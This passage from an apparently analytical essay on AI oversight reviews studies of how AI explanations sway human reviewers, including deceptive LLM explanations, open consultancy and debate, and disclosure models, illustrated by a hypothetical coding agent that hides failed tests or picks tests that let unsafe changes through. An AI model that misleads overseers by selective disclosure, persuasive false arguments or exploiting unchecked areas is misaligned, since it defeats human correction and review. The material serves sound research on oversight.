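The kinds of help that raised people's accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. Compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would raise people's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Written explanations would therefore look beneficial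 in an evaluation based on average accuracy for almost any AI good enough to use, even though they made the AI's errors more harmful.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues credit expertise, but the physicians' low accuracy without AI is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Their unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right. Even among the physicians, this deference was more common when they saw the AI's advice and written explanation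 before making their own diagnosis.

### Right advice with wrong explanations

An explanation can do harm even when the overseer is right to accept the output. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's advice alone, with advice and a correct explanation, or with correct advice and an incorrect explanation. The researchers then tested how well participants could do the task by themselves.

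People who saw incorrect explanations were worse at classifying buildings with the AI's help, even though its advice was right. They were also worse at classifying buildings on their own afterwards, and the reasons they gave for their choices were more often flawed. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, because people learned a false method from the explanations and then used it.

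Measures such as the wrong acceptance rate would miss this harm, since every output in question was right, but it matters for later oversight. Suppose a coding agent makes a sound change to the login service but falsely describes how the service handles passwords. The engineer is right to approve the change but now has a mistaken picture of the service, which will make a later error there harder to catch. The study's participants were learning an unfamiliar task, however, and an engineer who already knew the service well would be more likely to notice the false description.

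### Why explanations raise acceptance

One proposed cause is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI because it gave no explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that users may take a model's displayed step-by-step reasoning as evidence that it knows more than they do. This cannot be the whole cause, because the content of an explanation also matters. Kim and colleagues' participants were more sceptical of explanations that contradicted themselves, and Spitzer and colleagues' participants absorbed the content of the explanations they read. The AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested became slightly stricter, on average, when the explanation was empty.

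An explanation may also reassure people without giving them any information about whether the answer is right, if it would look equally good either way. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the justifications almost the same for right and wrong answers, with averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Yet when the AI was wrong, adding an explanation cut the share of cases in which people wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, and it raised their confidence in their own answer.

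Xu and colleagues suggest how a written explanation might reassure someone looking at an ambiguous picture. If the text mentions an irregular border, the reader may look at the mole again and see one. The explanations in their study rarely invented features, but they often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced users it can become part of the evidence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) offers weaker support. It found that well-written accounts of a forecasting model's predictions could reassure readers while masking the model's failures, but the readers were AI models, and the paper leaves open whether people would respond the same way.

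Explanations can also make people suspicious for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender-related words and others highlighted task-relevant ones. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gender-related words, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

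The remaining explanation is that checking takes effort. According to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people mostly think quickly and rely on shortcuts, so they do not work through an explanation carefully enough to find flaws. Comments from Bansal and colleagues' participants fit this account. Only 17 people (5%) said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and on the logic questions the share was 2%. The comments do not show whether people were unable to check or decided it was not worth the trouble.

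### When explanations reduce overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who receive AI advice will follow it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it, depending on which offers the best return for the effort. On this account, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them was about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people had to estimate the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation was a list of ingredients whose calories they would have had to estimate and add up. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task.

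Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations change how often people follow wrong AI advice. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation, as in earlier research. On hard mazes, they followed it less often when they had an explanation, and even less often when the explanation was easier to understand. Paying people more for right answers also made them follow wrong advice less often, which suggests that doing so is not a fixed habit of thought. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

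A simplified version of the account shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a right decision is worth v to the overseer, the AI is right with probability a, solving the task alone costs s in effort, and checking the explanation costs k. Suppose also that solving and checking always lead to the right decision. The three options are then worth:

- following the AI: av
- solving alone: v − s
- checking the explanation: v − k

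Checking is the best option only if k is less than both s and (1 − a)v, the expected loss from following the AI blindly. The maze studies varied s through the difficulty of the maze, k through the difficulty of the explanation, and v through the payment. The remaining quantity, a, may help explain Bansal and colleagues' results with book reviews. Participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes, so they had reason to lower their estimate of a, and reading the reviews themselves took little effort.

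The other experiments mostly fit too. Kim and colleagues' participants could check an explanation only against the sources, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when sources were provided. Evaluators of early-stage proposals had no quick way to test whether a rejection was justified. k is lower for physicians than for the public because physicians can compare an explanation with what they already know.

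The strongest recent evidence that written explanations can help people catch errors comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used the same kind of LSAT logic question as Bansal and colleagues. People who saw only the AI's answer answered correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less, raising overall accuracy to 55.5%.

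This is a much better result than Bansal and colleagues obtained, perhaps because the explanations differed. Theirs were human-written arguments of at most two sentences. A language model may set out more of the reasoning, which gives the reader more places to notice a mistake. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to judge an argument about it, unlike a question about the population of Brazil. Giving readers the relevant facts may also help them judge arguments in other tasks. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that discussed extracts from the evidence did not increase overreliance in fact-checking. Even with the best explanations in the LSAT experiment, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

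People may not know whether they have checked something, though the cost-benefit account assumes that they do. Wright quotes a warning in the innovation study about an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel that they understand a decision because they have read a convincing rationale for it. If reading the explanation feels like checking it, a shorter, clearer text could be easier to read without making errors easier to find. The maze studies avoided this problem because a path drawn through a maze is easy to verify by eye.

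Even perfectly reliable checks may not be worth an overseer's time when errors are rare. Suppose approving a bad change to the login service does as much harm as losing ten hours of an engineer's work. If the agent is wrong one time in five, a check is worthwhile as long as it takes less than two hours. If the agent is wrong one time in a hundred, the limit is six minutes. An engineer who skips longer checks is behaving sensibly if the agent's errors are accidents, but a misaligned agent could exploit this, because its good record would make checking seem wasteful.

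## Whether false explanations convince as well as true ones

Premise 3 is that, for many wrong outputs, a capable system can find an explanation about as convincing as a true one. The experiments described so far provide only indirect evidence about this. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, but no one had instructed the model that wrote those justifications to mislead anyone. In three later experiments, researchers had language models argue for answers that the researchers knew were wrong.

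### What a false explanation adds to a wrong answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false". The other group also saw a short explanation from GPT-3, an early language model. Both groups saw right and wrong labels, and the explanations for wrong labels were deceptive, arguing that a false headline was true or a true one false. The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression on all 11,780 ratings.

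| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label alone caused most of the change in how believable people found the headlines. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones by a further quarter of a point each, which was enough to make people find false headlines more believable than true ones. Honest explanations added less to the effect of right labels, 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones.

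Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead, and deceptive explanations had no reliable effect on their ratings beyond that of the label. Wrong labels alone had already raised ratings of false statements to 3.48 and lowered ratings of true ones to 2.43, so explanations could add little.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a larger effect when the AI could argue its case in conversation. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them. The last of the five was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer to it. 17% of students switched to the wrong answer when the advice was a single line naming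 it, and 42% switched when they could exchange messages with the language model GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes.

In a conversation, the AI can respond to doubts as they come up, so a fixed written explanation might have persuaded fewer people. The instructions also differed slightly, describing the one-line message as a hint from an "experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner as "an advisor", which may have sounded more reliable.

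### False explanations compared with true ones

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does.

A simpler possibility is that the deceptive explanations had more room to change people's beliefs. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't become much more confident when an explanation agrees, but can become much less confident when it disagrees. The preregistered analysis plan also didn't include this comparison between deceptive and honest explanations. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that false explanations make better arguments than true ones. The comparison with bare labels is firmer evidence that even an early model could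 write false explanations that persuaded people. The researchers had generated five explanations for each headline and kept the best, but a system that can draft several explanations could also select among them.

Fan and colleagues measured trust in each answer rather than change in belief. They showed 205 participants 40 exam questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and an explanation for it. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and indicated what they based each rating on.

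| Basis of the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Raters based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and for those ratings the difference between wrong and right answers was small enough to be due to chance.

The table groups individual ratings rather than participants, so it doesn't show that some people think for themselves while others believe whatever they read. The same participant could rely on the explanation for a question about contract law and on their own knowledge for one about biology. Because people tend to cite their own knowledge when they have some, the first row comes largely from questions that participants could not answer themselves. On those questions, the explanations gave them almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Across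 all questions, right answers received about 0.37 points more trust than wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues did not measure whether participants would have acted on the answers. Every answer came with an explanation, so the results don't show whether the explanations raised trust in wrong answers or merely failed to lower it. The researchers also removed the explanations that an AI model had rated least trustworthy and any with obvious fabrications, so the remaining ones were better than a typical batch.

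Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues identified 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the person's first answer and the person couldn't tell from the AI's earlier record whether it was right this time. People switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong, a modest advantage for true arguments.

The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who seemed to find false positions harder to defend. On the final question, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5, the model in that experiment, did so 78% and 63% of the time. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth matters less when an AI is arguing, since GPT-5's smaller gap could be due to chance. But GPT-5 persuaded people of wrong answers about as often as human advisers persuaded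 them of right ones.

### When the truth has an advantage

The advantage that Jones and colleagues found for true arguments over false ones depended on how confident people were in their first answer. According to their statistical model, it was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage grew mainly because confident people were harder to mislead when their first answer was right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's chance of talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its chance of correcting a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%. This suggests that the advantage depended more on what people already knew than on any quality of the true arguments that an uninformed reader could recognise.

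Question difficulty had a similar effect in Fan and colleagues' study. On easy questions, people's trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers was only 0.14 points among participants aged 18 to 24, but 1.07 among the small group aged 65 and over, who also relied more on their own knowledge.

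Trust also varied by subject area. People trusted wrong answers less than right ones in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), but more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76). This fits the idea that false explanations do best where checking is hard, since a reader can work through a mathematical argument on the page but usually has to take a medical fact on trust. Politics and history fit less well. They also depend on facts, yet people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.71 against 5.00), perhaps because more of them remembered the facts.

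Readers can sometimes notice bad logic even when they lack the facts. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically invalid if its claims could be true and its conclusion still false. They estimate that invalidity reduced belief in false headlines with deceptive explanations by 0.35 points. For true headlines that the AI called false, they found no reliable effect. Even where noticing bad logic helps, it gives limited protection, because a false explanation can be logically valid if it starts from a false claim. The coding agent's claim that nothing else depends on the login service's old behaviour could be such a false claim.

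Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of reflection, which measures whether people resist intuitive but wrong answers, and found no clear sign that high scorers were less affected by deceptive explanations. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

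Some wrong answers are hard to defend. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of the conversations. Across all the experiments, the AI models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in only one of 1,467 when defending a right one.

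Such concessions made the truth look more persuasive than it might be against a more persistent system. When Jones and colleagues left out the conversations with concessions, truth's overall advantage shrank and fell just short of statistical significance, although it still depended on people's confidence. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of conversations when defending wrong answers to the remaining questions.

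The false arguments usually contained an error that a well-informed reader could have caught. The AI models made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations where they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they argued for a right one. Conversations that misled people without any false statement made up only 1.4% of the total. An overseer with a reference book and enough time might therefore have done much better than the participants, who had agreed not to consult outside sources.

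### Whether people learn that an assistant is unreliable

People might become suspicious after several false explanations, even if a single one looks much like a true one. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving some students an assistant whose first four pieces of advice were all right and others an assistant whose first four were all wrong. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, both kinds of assistant then argued for a wrong answer to the last question. The table shows how often they succeeded in conversation.

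| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded more students, but the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. Both assistants were also defending wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether true explanations persuade better than false ones. Results were similar in the second experiment, where students were unsure about the last question. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

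Fan and colleagues' participants became slightly more cautious over the 40 questions. Three quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, and their average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5.

With feedback, students became much less willing to follow an assistant that had always been wrong, but more willing to follow one that had always been right. When the latter then gave a wrong answer, it misled 67% of them, compared with 38% of the students who had received no feedback. Feedback taught students how reliable the assistant had been, which helps only if it keeps behaving the same way, and a misaligned system may not.

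Students also had trouble telling whether the assistant was misleading them on purpose. In the first experiment, everyone received feedback, so students with the consistently wrong assistant could see that it was often wrong. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers, but on seven-point scales these students rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate misleading at 5.9. An engineer in the same position would not know whether to correct the agent or stop using it.

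### If the system chooses which answer to defend

In these experiments, the researchers decided which answers the AI would defend. In actual use, an AI system normally makes that choice itself. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this can reduce the problem, though it might seem to make it worse.

Roger's argument compares two ways of consulting an AI that knows more than its judge. In consultancy, the AI argues for an answer assigned to it, which is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer. For a question with two possible answers, training goes as follows:

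1. The AI chooses an answer.
2. It writes a case for that answer.
3. The judge reads the case and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
4. The AI receives that estimate as its reward.

Once training is over, Roger takes whichever answer the AI chooses as the final one, without asking the judge again.

Suppose the judge accepts the case for the right answer with probability r and the case for the wrong answer with probability w. In consultancy the judge can be correct by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so

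accuracy = ½r + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(r − w)

In open consultancy, training pushes the AI towards whichever answer is more likely to be accepted, which is always the right one if r is greater than w and always the wrong one if w is greater.

| r (right case accepted) | w (wrong case accepted) | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 55% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% | 0% |

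If the judge still ruled on each answer after training, the last column would read 80% and 20%.

The first row is close to the rates of 81% and 71% that Jones and colleagues found across their pooled conversations. In ordinary consultancy, a judge with those rates detects falsehood barely better than a coin flip. But by Roger's argument, the same judge could train an AI to be right every time, because the result depends only on which rate is higher, not on the size of the gap.

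For that to happen, the sign has to be the same on every question. If one question in ten belonged in the second row, consultancy would drop from 55% to 54%, and open consultancy would drop from 100% to 90%. The AI would be wrong on exactly the questions where a false case convinces better, and further training would make it more consistently wrong on them.

Roger argues that training can favour right answers even if the AI doesn't know in advance what will convince the judge, and that this ignorance can help. Suppose a judge has to rely on quotations from a large collection of texts but can read only Spanish, the language of 2% of the texts. A Spanish quotation that supports the right answer makes the judge certain of it, while a quotation in any other language leaves the judge at 50%. The AI doesn't know about this limitation, so to the AI, the judge recognises the right answer only sometimes,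 apparently at random. Arguing for the right answer earns an average reward of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and arguing for the wrong one earns no more than 0.50. Training therefore favours the right answer everywhere, including in the 98% of texts that the judge can't read.

This works like a random audit, and like an audit it fails if the one being checked knows the schedule. Once the AI learns that the judge reads only Spanish, right and wrong answers in every other language earn the same reward. The same would be true of a coding agent that had learned which folders the engineer never opens. Roger accepts that when the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing, an AI that wants to give the wrong answer can do so every time, whereas ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time.

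Roger lists other ways open consultancy could fail. A system might avoid making a good case for the truth during training, so it would never be rewarded for doing so. A few wrong answers might cause a catastrophe before training could correct the behaviour. Or the system might become so persuasive that it can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, which is the strongest form of premise 3.

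The argument applies beyond this set-up because, as Roger notes, RLHF is close to open consultancy. In both, the model chooses its own answer and gets more reward for a convincing one. However, the reward model in RLHF may already have learned many of the true answers, which would somewhat favor honest answers on questions that people can answer.

### Whether convincingness depends on the protocol

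Akbir Khan, who works on methods for overseeing AI systems that know more than their judges, replied that r and w depend on the judge and on the protocol (the rules that determine what the judge hears and in what order), rather than being fixed properties of arguments. In Khan's example, someone with the right skills can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational (a fraction of two whole numbers) and that it is irrational. A judge who cannot follow the proofs might accept either argument if they saw only that one, but would have to choose between them if they saw both.

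When the judge sees only one side, r and w can both be high, and Khan sees no reason to assume that r is greater. If w is greater, ordinary consultancy is the better method, at 45% compared with 0% in the example, because a misaligned system that can choose its answer will mislead whenever it can. Khan regards open consultancy as a useful point of comparison in AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to keep systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In that setting, the judge often understands the work but cannot check all of it. Khan considers open consultancy less suitable when the judge lacks the expertise to evaluate the argument at all.

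In response, Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, because arguments often need to be set against each other. But he maintained that it is an empirical question when this starts to matter.

The experiments support part of each position. As Khan argued, the size of the truth's advantage depended on the judge. It was substantial for people who were confident and close to zero for people who weren't. On Fan and colleagues' hardest questions the advantage was reversed, at least for trust, and those are the conditions under which Roger's method would train a system to be wrong. But right answers still had the advantage overall with Jones and colleagues' participants, who were far from expert and answered only about half of the questions correctly by themselves in the first three experiments.

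This evidence does not show how often false explanations would persuade overseers of advanced AI systems on the questions they have to judge. Exam questions and puzzles have short answers and settled facts, whereas the question of whether a new model is safe to deploy has neither. An overseer may also know much less about the subject than a student knows about physics, and so be less able to recognise a false explanation.

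### Measuring whether telling the truth pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy, the usual measure of an oversight method, is the wrong measure of whether a system has a reason to be honest. They imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge in their imagined protocol would therefore have been over 90% accurate on these problems while providing no oversight.

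This is also why researchers assign the answers in ordinary consultancy. A researcher who had run such experiments explained in the comments on *Open consultancy* that starting from an even chance makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the protocol. But assigning the answers this way also makes consultancy easy to beat, since half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer.

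Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure the reward for honesty directly. The judge hears an AI argue for the true answer and gives that answer a probability p(true). In a separate run, the judge hears an AI argue for the false answer and gives that one a probability p(false). The two need not add up to 1, because they come from different runs. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

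In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is about 0.29. If r and w are taken as the two probabilities, the two rows of the earlier table have scores of 0.13 and −0.13. A positive score means an AI trained to be believed does better by telling the truth. Researchers can calculate the score separately for each protocol and judge, so it does not require the assumption that Khan objected to.

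The same paper models how closely an AI's behaviour follows its reward. The probability that the AI argues for the true answer is 1/(1 + e^(−ASD/β)), where a small β means that it responds even to slight differences in reward. With an ASD of 0.13, the AI argues for the truth 94% of the time if β is 0.05, but only 53% if β is 1. Roger's figure of 100% is the limit as β approaches zero, and the even split of ordinary consultancy is the limit as β becomes large. So although only the sign of the difference matters in principle, a small difference may have little effect on what an AI learns in practice.

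Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. A small model, GPT-4o mini, was the judge, and several stronger models made the arguments. For these results they used a different scoring formula, which ranges from −2 to 2 and, as the paper writes it, equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false).

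| What the judge received | Score | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from one AI | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, with questions to the AI | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate scored highest, at about 1.4. A single argument did not increase the advantage the truth already had from the judge's own knowledge, and letting the judge question the AI removed most of that advantage. The paper attributes this to interaction making the judge easier to manipulate.

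That conclusion may hold only for weak judges. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversation seemed to help people recognise the truth. Among students who received no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it on the first four questions when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. With one-line messages instead of conversation, the figures were 25% and 32%. The students were confident about most of the questions, and perhaps knew enough to challenge the weak points in the assistant's argument. GPT-4o mini may have been less able to do this against a much stronger model.

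Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a positive average score in every protocol they tested, so honesty was the better strategy on average, though possibly not on every question. They recommend that future work look at the lowest scores, since a single piece of vulnerable code that passes review might be enough for a system to escape its developers' control. The lowest scores are also the relevant ones for premise 3, because a misaligned system can choose where to mislead.

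To find the questions with the lowest scores in advance, researchers need a model that argues for the false answer as skilfully as a misaligned system would. For now they can only instruct a model to act like such a system, and the sourdough conversations suggest that it may not do this very well.

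## Misleading by selecting true facts

When the AI models in Jones and colleagues' experiments misled people, they nearly always made at least one false statement, which a well-informed overseer could have caught. But an explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the coding agent runs forty tests on its change to the login service and three fail. Its description lists twelve of the tests that passed. The engineer can rerun all twelve, get the same results, and still think the change is better than it is. Checking each statement doesn't help, because the agent left out the failed tests.

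Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their buyers. Many of their models rule out lying, so the results show how much someone can achieve just by choosing which true facts to reveal.

### What a sceptical overseer can infer from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but may leave the label blank or write something vague, such as "at least three".

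Suppose that every number is equally likely, and that buyers at first treat a blank label as the sign of an average box, with 50 apples. That price can't last:

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples earn more by stating the number, so they do.
2. The boxes that are still blank hold 50 apples or fewer, about 25 on average, and buyers lower their offers to match.
3. Sellers with more than 25 apples now state the number too, and the average blank box falls to about 12.
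4. This continues until only sellers with empty boxes leave the label blank.

A vague label doesn't help the seller either. Buyers read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". They assume the worst quality that fits the label, and a seller who expects this reveals everything. Grossman's result doesn't depend on competition or concern for reputation, because his seller has no competitors and no long-term relationship with the buyers.

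Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who may conceal any of his data on a product but not misreport it. As long as the buyer takes each report seriously and allows for the salesman's motives, the salesman ends up concealing nothing that matters to the purchase.

The same logic could protect the engineer. If the company requires the same 40 tests for every change and a description gives only 37 results, the engineer should assume that the other three tests failed. An agent that expects this response gains nothing by omitting failed results.

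### When the overseer doesn't know what the system knows

The protection depends on a strong assumption that Milgrom spelled out, that the buyer can verify both facts about the product and statements like "I have reported everything I know." Grossman's buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples. The engineer usually knows much less about the agent. If the description doesn't mention a security scan, the agent may have hidden a bad result or never run the scan.

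Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose. The apple example shows the effect if half of the sellers have not counted their apples. Those sellers leave their labels blank because they have nothing to report, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. The steps then go differently:

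1. Sellers who have counted more than 50 apples state the number, as before.
2. Two thirds of the blank boxes now belong to sellers who haven't counted, with an average of 50 apples. The other third belong to sellers who have counted 50 or fewer, with an average of about 25. The average blank box holds about 42.
3. Sellers who have counted more than 42 state the number, which lowers the average only slightly, to just over 41.
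4. Sellers who have counted 41 or fewer earn more from a blank label than from an accurate one, so the process stops.

The buyers pay what a blank box is worth on average, so they have made no mistake, but a seller who knows that the box is empty still gets paid for 41 apples. If 90% of sellers have counted their apples, those who find 23 or fewer stay silent, and at 99% the cutoff falls to eight. So the protection returns gradually as buyers become surer that the seller is informed. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found a similar pattern in a model of firms and investors. The more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the worse its news has to be before it stays silent.

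A complete log of the agent's tests would put the engineer in a position closer to that of Grossman's buyers, because a missing result would stand out. But a log can't record everything the agent noticed. An agent that reads a file and spots a weakness may leave the same log as one that reads the file and misses it. The engineer is also unsure how capable the agent is, which makes its silence look more innocent, since a less capable agent would have had nothing to report.

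The problem also remains when the audience has some knowledge of its own. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), investors have private information about a firm, but its manager still discloses only news that is favourable enough.

### Limited attention and too little scepticism

Selection can work even when the overseer knows exactly what information the system has. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, say five facts out of forty. The salesman reports the five most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those five. The buyer understands what the salesman is doing but still loses most of the information. If a description has room for only five test results, an agent whose change passed all forty tests and one whose change passed only five can both report five passes.

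There are about 658,000 ways to choose five facts from forty, so finding the most persuasive set may take a lot of searching when the facts matter in combination. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) makes this point about persuasion in general, treating the computation needed to produce persuasive messages as a key part of the difficulty. An AI system can search through far more combinations than a human adviser could, so selection may become more effective as systems gain computing power and skill.

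People are also less sceptical than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

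Engineers seldom find out what an agent left out of its description of a change. If the change works, nothing alerts them to a failed test that the agent didn't mention. If it breaks something months later, they may never connect the fault with the omission.

### Choosing what to find out

An agent can also influence the overseer by choosing what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but by law must report whatever the investigation finds. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows the design and its purpose.

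The same reasoning applies to code review. Suppose that 40% of an agent's changes are safe and that the overseer approves a change if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. Without more information, the overseer rejects everything. Now suppose the agent reports "safe" for every safe change and for two thirds of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 changes:

- 40 are safe, and the agent reports all of them as safe.
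- 60 are unsafe, and the agent reports 40 of them as safe and 20 as unsafe.

A change with a "safe" report therefore has a 40 in 80 chance of being safe, which is just enough for the overseer to approve it. The overseer approves all 80, including the 40 that are unsafe.

The agent could make all of these reports without lying. It could use "safe" to mean "passed the security test", having picked a test that every safe change passes but that two in three unsafe changes also pass.

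The reports don't improve the overseer's accuracy. An overseer who rejects every change is right about the 60 unsafe ones. An overseer who follows the reports is also right 60 times, approving the 40 safe changes and rejecting 20 of the unsafe ones, but the agent gets 80 changes approved instead of none.

More generally, let p be the share of changes that are safe, t the probability of safety that the overseer requires, and x the share of unsafe changes that the agent reports as safe. The overseer approves a change with a "safe" report if

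p / (p + (1 − p)x) ≥ t

so the largest share of unsafe changes that the agent can get through is

x = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t)

At that value, the overseer approves a share p/t of all changes. The table shows the results when 40% of changes are safe.

| Probability of safety required | Changes approved per 100 | Unsafe changes approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 90% | 44.4 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 40.4 | 0.4 |

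A stricter overseer who requires 90% does much better and still approves every safe change, because the agent has to switch to a more revealing test to win any approvals. If the agent kept using the old test, this overseer would reject everything, including the 40 safe changes.

The formula also assumes that the overseer would reject changes without a report. This is false for an agent with a good record. If 95% of its changes are safe and the overseer requires only a 90% chance of safety, the overseer would approve them all without a report. An agent whose only goal is approval then does best by choosing a test that reveals nothing, because an informative test could only reduce approvals.

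### If the overseer doesn't know the reporting rule

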